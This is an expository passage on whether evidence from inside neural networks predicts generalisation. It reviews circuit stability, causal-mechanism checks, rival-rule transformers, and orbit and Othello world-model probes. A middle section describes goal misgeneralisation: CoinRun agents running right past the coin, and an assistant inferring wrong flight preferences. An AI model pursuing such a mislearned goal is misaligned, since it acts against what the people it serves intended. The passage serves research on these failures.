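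Buckner also recommends triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers study the same question with several methods and trust an answer more if it recurs. Triangulation adds a requirement to the argument from agreement: the methods must differ in whatever might have produced the artefact. Photographs from a hundred cameras, for example, may all contain lens flares because all the cameras have lenses. He notes that researchers who do not know which part of a network's design or training produces a feature do not know what to vary.

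A fifth model design trained on MNLI would probably have agreed with the other four on the word-overlap rule. A better check would have been to change the training data, using sentence pairs that other people had written under different instructions.

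## Whether the model computes the answer the same way throughout

A test can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are about 8 quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers to add, so a test with a million problems covers about one pair in 8 billion. People trust long addition without testing it this way because they can see from its steps that it works for any two numbers. If researchers could find the procedure a network uses and show that the network uses it for every input, they would have a reason to trust its untested answers.

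Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares checking whether a model computes the answer the same way throughout to proving that a program is correct instead of running it on every input. Sun gives the example of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. A model could go through the string and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1, which works for any length. A model that learns a separate method for each length can store only a limited number of them, so it must fail beyond some length.

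The argument for trusting a consistent procedure goes as follows:

1. The model gets familiar cases right by a certain procedure.
2. It uses the same procedure on unfamiliar cases.
3. The procedure is also right for the unfamiliar cases.
4. So the model will get the unfamiliar cases right.

Evidence from inside the network mainly supports premise 2. Premise 3 needs separate support, because a model can apply a wrong rule, such as word overlap, just as consistently as a right one.

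Even premise 2 depends on samples. Researchers study a network's procedure by running it on some inputs, interfering with parts of it, and averaging the effects, because they cannot read the procedure the way a programmer reads code. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore treats a claim about a network's internal causes as an estimate for a stated range of inputs and interventions, and shows how to calculate confidence intervals for it. Like a test score, such an estimate applies only to the distribution the inputs came from.

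### Circuit stability

Sun measures how consistently a model computes its answers across the parts of a task. In this kind of stability, the type of problem changes, and the importance of each connection inside the network should stay about the same. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the task into subtasks, for instance by the number of digits in each number to be added.
2. Remove one connection e between two components of the network, and measure how much worse the model does on subtask s. With L as a measure of error, the connection's score is the average over the subtask of L(network without e) − L(whole network). Do this for every connection.
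3. Rank the connections by their scores, and calculate the correlation between the rankings for two subtasks.
4. Average the correlation over pairs of subtasks, drawn at random according to how common each subtask is. If there are several ways of dividing the task, use the one with the lowest average.

Sun calls the list of scores a soft circuit, because it gives every connection a degree of importance, whereas an ordinary circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out. The correlation is Spearman's, which for n connections without ties is

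ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a connection's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

This invented network has four connections. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model loses on each subtask when each connection is removed, with the rank in brackets.

| Connection | Long number + short number | Equal lengths | Short number + long number |
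|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (1) | 32 (1) | 2 (4) |
| B | 25 (2) | 12 (3) | 6 (3) |
| C | 10 (3) | 15 (2) | 30 (1) |
| D | 3 (4) | 1 (4) | 14 (2) |

The ranks in the first two subtasks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The ranks in the first and third differ by 3, 1, 2 and 2, so Σd² is 18 and ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. For the second and third, ρ is −0.4. The network seems to add one way when the first number is at least as long as the second, and another way when the first number is shorter.

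If all three subtasks are equally common, the average in step 4 is 0.24. (A draw can pick the same subtask twice, which counts as a correlation of 1.) If problems with the short number first make up only 2% of cases, and the other two subtasks 49% each, the average rises to 0.84. Sun intends this, arguing that skills for rare subtasks are unimportant. But circuit stability then has the same weakness as average accuracy, since a model can score well even if it handles a rare type of case in a completely different way.

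If two connections do the same job, removing either one does little damage, so both score low even though the model needs one of them. In a ranking of thousands of connections, differences among the many unimportant ones can also outweigh differences among the few that matter.

### Addition and brackets

Sun applied the method to gemma-2-2b, an open Google model with 2 billion weights and more than 79,000 connections. Each number in an addition had between one and eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. When Sun grouped subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, they fell into about five families: numbers of equal length, lengths that differ by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. The number of families depends on the threshold, ranging from one at 0.4 to a separate family for each subtask close to 1. A separate circuit-mapping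 method that uses no threshold produced much the same groups.

The order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, so a model that had mastered addition should do equally well in either order. On 1,000 problems from each subtask, gemma-2-2b tended to do better when the longer number came first, and swapping the numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20%. Accuracy declined smoothly within a family of subtasks as the numbers got longer, but it dropped steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different families, such as from two six-digit numbers to a six-digit and a seven-digit number.

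Anyone could have found the effect of swapping the numbers by swapping them and checking the model's answers, without examining its internals. The circuits helped by suggesting what to test. They also fit the earlier finding that language models do arithmetic with many partial rules, since such a model has no single procedure to apply to every problem.

Sun's second experiment tested phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion weights, on evaluating logical expressions. Brackets don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, so "not (not True)" and "not not True" are both true. But adding brackets cut the model's accuracy by 40% and tended to reverse its answers. The model also used measurably different circuits for expressions with and without brackets.

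When an expression contains both "not" and "and", brackets can change the answer. "Not True and False" is false, because "not" applies only to "True", while "not (True and False)" is true. Sun argues that a good model should switch circuits here. phi-1.5 did switch, and was about equally accurate with and without brackets.

Sun counts the same measurement result as a fault in one case and a merit in the other. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to know in advance which subtasks call for the same procedure. That is easy in logic and arithmetic, but much harder for questions such as whether a conclusion follows from a long report.

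Sun also tested whether models compute more consistently when they write out their reasoning first. The models judged sentences such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", which is false because he plays soccer. Written reasoning raised both accuracy and circuit stability for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. However, Sun divided the sentences into five groups at random rather than by kind, so the result, as Sun acknowledges, is closer to a measure of how much the circuit varies from sample to sample.

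### When two circuits are the same procedure

Circuits can differ in structure, which many researchers would take as a sign of different procedures, and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. They found 75 circuits in five small language models, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The circuits for common and rare words differed in structure, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance on its own.

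Repeated searches with the same kind of word also produced different circuits. When several connections can do the same job, the search keeps only some of them, and small differences in the data can change which ones. The tests did detect real differences in small networks that Makou and colleagues had trained to follow two separate rules.

Better search methods may reduce this noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that leaves out components whose role is sensitive to changes in the data. When the researchers repeated the search on altered or unusual images of the same objects, the new circuits generally overlapped more with the original ones under this method than under ordinary methods.

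Sun's soft circuits don't require choosing which connections to keep, but two different soft circuits can still carry out the same procedure. Sun considers this desirable, because a model with two mechanisms for one job is more complicated than it needs to be, and simpler models should generalise better. This argument assumes that simpler individual models tend to do better on new data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that establishes this.

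A researcher can also easily mistake two procedures for one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed additions with questions about which object is in which box. For example, the model reads that box D holds a key and box C a rose, and has to name what is in box D. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found with additions alone was almost useless for the box questions, and vice versa. Yet a search on the mixture returned a single circuit, containing parts of both procedures, that reproduced 92% of the model's performance on additions and 70% on the box questions.

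Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, in models with up to 8 billion weights. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each variant's circuit also work for the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for both variants, and in 7 pairs neither did. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

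Both experiments suggest that comparing the structure of circuits is a poor way to test premise 2. A better test is to take the circuit from one subtask and check whether it can perform another subtask.

### Checking that the right variable is at work

Measuring circuit stability doesn't require an account of what the model is computing. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) start with such an account and use it to predict whether individual answers are right. They assume that a model that is consistently right must be using a systematic solution, and that its answer to a new input is less likely to be right if it isn't using that solution.

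One task Huang and colleagues study is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. A systematic solution first determines whether the answer is the first or the second name, then gives that name. To find the part of the network's internal state that represents this position, they copy a candidate part from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another and check whether the answer changes as it would under this solution. They do this only with familiar inputs.

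Their main method, counterfactual simulation, repeats the copying with an unfamiliar input. Suppose the names are now in another language and the answer should be the first name. The researchers copy the part that should carry "first" into a run on a familiar sentence, such as "When Anna and Tom met, Anna gave a book to". The model would normally answer "Tom", but if the copied part really carries "first", it will answer "Anna". They try this with k familiar sentences and calculate

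score = (runs in which the model gives the predicted answer) / k

A score of 0.9 suggests that the model computed the position in the usual way, so its answer for the unfamiliar sentence is probably right.

Their other method, value probing, takes less computation. They train a simple classifier on familiar inputs to read the position from the same part of the internal state. On a new input, the score is the classifier's confidence in its best guess. The position is clear if the classifier gives 98% to "first", but if it gives 55% to "first" and 45% to "second", the model may not have worked out the position properly.

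Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two existing approaches. One uses the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. The other trains a classifier, called a probe, to use the network's internal state, usually at the last word of the prompt, to tell right answers from wrong ones. The part of the state the probe reads may not have caused the answer.

They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: completing sentences with names, deciding whether a price lay within a range (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). For each task, they chose two ways of making the inputs unfamiliar that lowered the model's accuracy without changing what the correct solution requires. The table shows one of these changes per task. The last four columns give AUCs for telling the model's right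 answers from its wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy (%) | Model's confidence, best version | Probe at last word | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: another language | 98 → 83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| PriceTag: another currency | 96 → 91 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| RAVEL: other worked examples in the prompt | 90 → 78 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
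| MMLU: distracting text | 65 → 55 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP: rephrased prompt | 97 → 92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC on unfamiliar inputs by 13.84% over the existing methods and performed best on eight of the ten changes. Value probing did much worse, with an average AUC of 0.75 over the ten changes, barely above the 0.72 for one simple measure of the model's confidence.

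Counterfactual simulation had an advantage over the probe mainly on unfamiliar inputs. On familiar PriceTag questions, the probe at the last word scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86. Many parts of a network's internal state correlate with correct answers on familiar data, but few still do on unfamiliar data, much as spurious cues fail outside the training distribution.

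Counterfactual simulation differs from the probe in its procedure as well as in the part of the network it uses, so this comparison does not show that the causal role of that part matters. A fairer comparison uses probes in both places. Averaged over the ten changes, a probe scored 0.78 on the parts with a known causal role and 0.71 at the last word. The two probes did about equally well on MMLU and UnlearnHP, so the difference comes from the other three tasks.

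The method works best when researchers already know a correct solution and the model uses it. The gain was small on MMLU, whose questions share little except their multiple-choice format. In its basic form, the method also checks the copied part against the model's own answer to the unfamiliar input, so it could give a high score to a model that consistently computes the wrong value. Some parts in the early layers strongly influenced the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computes them easily in either case.

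### Models that follow rival rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* whether a feature inside a network has to cause an answer in order to predict it. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training examples. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

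| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | yes |
| `())` | reject | reject | yes |
| `())(` | accept | reject | no |

All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On strings like the last one, some models followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule. A small third group accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. These models did not use that heuristic on familiar strings, where it would have wrongly accepted half of the strings they had to reject, so their answers on familiar strings did not reveal it.

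Li and colleagues then tried to predict which rule a model would follow by looking at its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. An attention head is a component that sets how much weight the model gives each earlier symbol. Some heads distinguished all other positions from those where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which violates the nesting rule. Models with at least one of these heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings.

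To test whether the heads carried out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to give equal weight to all earlier symbols. Models with heads that had always given more weight to the positions that break the rule then followed it less, as one would expect. Models with heads that had favoured different positions depending on how the string ended followed it more. This second kind of head had therefore worked against the rule, even though its presence was just as good a sign that a model followed it. Disabling heads one at a time gave the same pattern.

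On familiar strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). A researcher who had tested only familiar strings might have concluded that these attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

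Backups are a problem for any method that judges a component by the effect of removing it, including Sun's. Even if the model follows the same rule on two subtasks, a connection can get a low score on one because a backup compensates for its removal, and a high score on the other because the backup fails.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 79 language models that turned statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", for example, both rules move "does". Models with an attention head that concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary usually followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, but disabling these heads left the models' behaviour on those sentences essentially unchanged.

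### Causes and signs

Li and colleagues draw an instrumentalist conclusion. Instrumentalists hold that the aim of a scientific theory is to predict observations, whether or not the things it mentions are real, while realists hold that good theories describe real things. On the instrumentalist view, the attention heads are useful because they predict the rule, even if they do not carry it out. Other sciences also use signs this way. In genetics, for instance, red hair goes with a different response to painkillers, which a doctor can use even though the hair does not affect the drug.

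Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) defend the causal view in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests, they distinguish three questions: whether some internal state correlates with refusing, whether changing that state changes how often the model refuses, and whether changing it would have changed the answer to one particular request. Answering one question does not settle the next. They argue that findings often fail to carry over to new conditions because researchers claim more than their evidence supports.

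Li and colleagues claim only that the heads predict the nesting rule, not that they carry it out. Their causal tests on unfamiliar strings correctly showed that one kind of head supported the rule and the other opposed it. The errors were assuming that a feature associated with a rule must be carrying it out, and testing components only on familiar inputs.

Instrumentalism relies on rules such as "models with these heads follow the nesting rule", which are themselves heuristics and are reliable only for some classes of models. Li and colleagues could check this one because they had hundreds of small models and knew how each behaved on unfamiliar strings. In networks with a different design or training data, models with the same heads might follow the counting rule. A developer with one large model cannot establish such a correlation. Knowing what a part does gives some reason to expect it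 to do the same elsewhere, but a quarter of the heads that worked against the nesting rule changed their behaviour on unfamiliar strings.

The causal view also has a problem, because the cause may not be unique. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only linear mappings, but then they are assuming that networks store information linearly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that many incompatible circuits can remain even when researchers accept only those that reproduce the behaviour and are as small as possible.

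Even a single neuron's behavior can fit two descriptions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the system choose the masculine form could be detecting doctors or men, and the system is biased only if it detects doctors. As in Goodman's riddle, the training data fit both descriptions, so only inputs from outside the training distribution can show which is right.

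*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that a network carries out an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever researchers can control the network as the algorithm predicts, even if the mapping between the two is contrived. But it denies that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour well. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can say whether the two judgements agree. If the child has learned a general method, that method should also work for arrows that point up or down. A good explanation should predict this kind of success. Its predictions are more likely to hold if it uses the network's own representations, so that new inputs fit into the same procedure.

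On this account, we should prefer the causal explanation that predicts better, which brings the causal view close to Li and colleagues' standard. The remaining difference may arise because the two groups asked different questions. Li and colleagues wanted to know which of two rules a model would follow, and a by-product of learning the rule can reveal that. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's answer to a particular question was right. A by-product is less useful for this because it may be present even when the model has not used the rule on that question.

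### Tests in 2026

Researchers have since tested whether circuits predict success in more models. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared the circuits that image classifiers use for the same object in different styles of picture. They scored each network by the average similarity between its circuits for the same class in two styles, minus the average similarity between its circuits for different classes. For example, a network scores 0.5 if its circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in sketches have a similarity of 0.8 and its circuits for dogs and horses have a similarity of 0.3.

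Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style the classifiers had not trained on, compared with 0.58 for CKA, a measure of how similar representations are. The classifiers ranged from a simple network to a modern transformer, which probably made them easier to rank than a set of similar models. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of styles grows, but the proof assumes that a more accurate model always has a higher score, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

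De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Sun's idea in larger models, reported in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 language models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights, the same 2,000 arithmetic problems in digits and in words. For each model and format, they identified a circuit, the 1% of units that contributed most to the model's answers. The overlap in the table is the number of units that a format's circuit shares with the circuit for digits, divided by the number of distinct units in the two circuits combined. An overlap of 0.145 means the circuits share about a quarter of their units.

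| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | – | – |
| English words | 36.4 | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9 | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8 | 0.069 | 0.47 |

The Italian correlation could be due to chance, because it was based on only 13 models. De Varda and colleagues also found that when a model made little use of its digit circuit on an individual problem written in words, it almost always got the problem wrong. When it used the circuit heavily, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. So the method predicts failure better than success, as one would expect if using the familiar procedure is necessary but not sufficient for a right answer. The method also depends on finding the circuit on problems that the model can solve, since circuits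 found on problems it got wrong did not predict success in other formats.

De Varda and colleagues say that they have no theory of why the method works, and that two formats can use the same units without using the same algorithm. Their result is therefore useful mainly as a prediction, even though they chose the units for their causal role. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internal workings of networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of this research, and discuss how to combine the research with tests of behaviour.

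In de Varda and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, entropy predicted correctness at least as well as use of the digit circuit did. Entropy is a much simpler signal, taken directly from the model's output, that measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. For problems in English, use of the circuit explained 11% of the variation in correctness and entropy explained 12%. The figures were 5% and 20% in Spanish, and 6% and 11% in Italian. The circuit added some information that entropy did not contain, but a user who could have only one of the two would do better with entropy.

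## Models trained from scratch on narrow data

McCoy and colleagues could expose the word-overlap rule because it gives the wrong answer on some sentence pairs, including a few in MNLI itself. Some training sets are too narrow to contain any such cases, so other rules fit them as well as the intended one. A model trained from scratch on such data starts from random weights, so it has no earlier learning that could help it generalise in the intended way.

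Let f be the intended rule and g a rule that relies on a spurious cue. If f(x) = g(x) for every input x that the training distribution D can produce, then

R(f, D) = R(g, D)

and the same is true of every part of D. A bigger test set does not help, because both rules get the same score on it. Dividing the data into sources does not help either, because the spurious cue passes the invariance condition whenever the intended one does. A tester needs inputs from outside D, or a look inside the network.

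*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives an example in which an assistant learns a user's taste in flights from two of her choices. Both times she took a non-stop night flight. Her real preferences give a flight −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. In one choice, the flight she took scores −10, and the two alternatives, each with a stop, score −12 and −13. An assistant with weights of 1, −5 and 2 scores the same flights 9, 1 and 3, and it predicts both of her choices correctly. But its weights favour expensive night flights, so it would tend to book the flight she likes least if it were offered several non-stop ones.

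### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes neural networks trained to play it by reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of supplying the correct move at each step. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward every time.

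When the coin was in a random place, the trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still avoided monsters and obstacles, so their skills had carried over to the new levels even though the goal had not.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% achieved by a simple program that just moved right and sometimes jumped. The simple program succeeded that often because the coin was often in its path. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

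The agents might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right, because the coin was next to a wall in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and all 114 times an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates at the wall whether or not a coin was there, so the same training had produced two different wrong rules in one system.

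The learner's inductive bias determines which rule it acquires in such cases. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though its training had not favoured colour over shape.

The CoinRun agents did much better at getting the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. BERT learned the word-overlap rule even though MNLI contains counterexamples, possibly because they make up only about 7 in 10,000 pairs.

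Variation can also be too slight to break the link between a reward and its location. Agents trained in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner helped more as the region grew, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Inspecting the internals of a network trained on the game CoinRun may not show what it has learned. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict the game's reward. The networks had low error on test data but badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar situations. One predicted a reward of 724 for an image designed to maximise its output. Standard interpretability tools showed that the networks represented the relevant features poorly, but did not make clear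 what they computed instead.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a law of gravity. For a planet circling a much heavier star, the two accounts predict almost the same positions, but only Newton's gives the force on the planet and applies to other kinds of motion.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions in each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations. The observations were a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the other half. The data came to 20 billion tokens, the symbols that a transformer reads. They trained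 a transformer with 109 million weights on this data alone, for 25 passes, to predict the next position.

The model's R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data, so its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

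### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested what the transformer had learned by fine-tuning it on small new tasks and studying how it generalised from them. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner has to favour some generalisations over others. A model that has learned Newton's laws should favour rules that depend on the state of the solar system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies.

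Their probe is easiest to follow in a simpler setting, a counter that moves along a row of squares. The model reads a list of moves, and the state is the square where the counter ends up. The tester gives each square a random answer, 0 or 1, fine-tunes the model on a few examples, and records its answers for other lists of moves. The tester then repeats this with new random answers. If m(x) is the fine-tuned model's answer for a list x, and φ(x) is the square where x ends, the two measures are

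R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same answer to lists that end on the same square (respecting the state), and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers to lists that end on different squares (distinguishing states).

Suppose a model has learned to count moves to the right and ignore moves to the left. The table shows its answers in four tasks, which together cover every way of assigning answers to squares 2 and 3. The fine-tuning examples contain no moves to the left.

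| Moves from square 1 | Ends on | Task 1 (2 is 0, 3 is 0) | Task 2 (2 is 0, 3 is 1) | Task 3 (2 is 1, 3 is 0) | Task 4 (2 is 1, 3 is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, right, left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, right | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, right, stay | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two lists that end on square 2 get the same answer in two of the four tasks, and the two that end on square 3 get the same answer in all four, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. Lists that end on different squares get the same answer in 12 of 16 comparisons, so D-IB is 0.25. A model that kept track of the square would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB, because the correct answer is the same for both squares in half the tasks. (Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect.) A model that always answered 0 would score 1 on R-IB but 0 on D-IB, which is why the probe uses both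 measures.

In the real version of this test, models did well with two squares and worse with more. With five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, although the next move it rated most likely was always legal.

The state of a solar system is a set of continuous quantities, so for orbits they used a more general version. They fine-tuned the transformer separately on each of 100 tasks, using 100 examples per task. In every task, the right answer was a simple function of the state. They compared the transformer's answers with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in very similar states.

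### Five laws of gravity

Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of this force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. It returned five different formulas.

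| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't depend on distance. The same search, run on the oracle's predictions, recovered Newton's law all five times.

They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, but their method doesn't fully support this. The samples, which they call "galaxies", each consisted of 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned model made all the predictions. If no short formula fits the predictions, the search may return a different, poorly fitting formula for each sample. The result does show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

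A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier star, so even a model that had learned Newton's law could not determine the force from the positions alone. Expecting the right forces might therefore seem unfair, but the researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search then returned m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

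### Just enough of the board

In the board game Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the moves of 20 million games, without showing them the board. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time.

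In the inductive bias probe, however, the transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while a transformer with random weights, fine-tuned on the same tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the transformer tend to generalise by the state of the board.

The researchers suspected that the networks grouped boards by their legal moves, since two different boards can allow exactly the same ones. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, and all five kinds of network showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, and even incorrect reconstructions often had exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

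The transformer was trained on twenty million games, but the task was narrow, because predicting legal moves requires only the information about the board that determines which moves are legal. Learning this partial information still helped with another task. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict which player had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

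### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the way the data encoded position. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to read a bin's position from the trained transformer's numbers for it, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circle in space came out as a fuzzy cloud. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such imprecise positions.

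The bins were not too coarse. In a simpler task with positions along a line, coarser bins gave better maps, because each bin then appeared more often in the data. If D is the amount of data and V the number of bins, the map's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. (Bins that are much too coarse make the predictions themselves inaccurate.)

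Giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but small errors build up from step to step until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training. With the right amount of noise, these models predicted orbits more accurately than those that used bins.

The models still did not learn forces well until Liu and colleagues also shortened the context, the number of past positions the model can use. The table shows how accurately the researchers could read two sets of quantities from the models' internal states.

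| Context | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Gravitational force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it. With two, it can continue in a straight line and correct for gravity:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

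Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the star is also 1. In one time step of 0.2, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is its true position to three decimal places. So a model that predicts this way needs the acceleration, and therefore the force.

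### Whether narrow data were to blame

Liu and colleagues trained both models only on orbits, and one came to represent forces almost perfectly. So narrow data do not prevent a model from learning something like Newton's account, but these data did not favor that account. The model with the long context, which fits ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two for the other model because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions.

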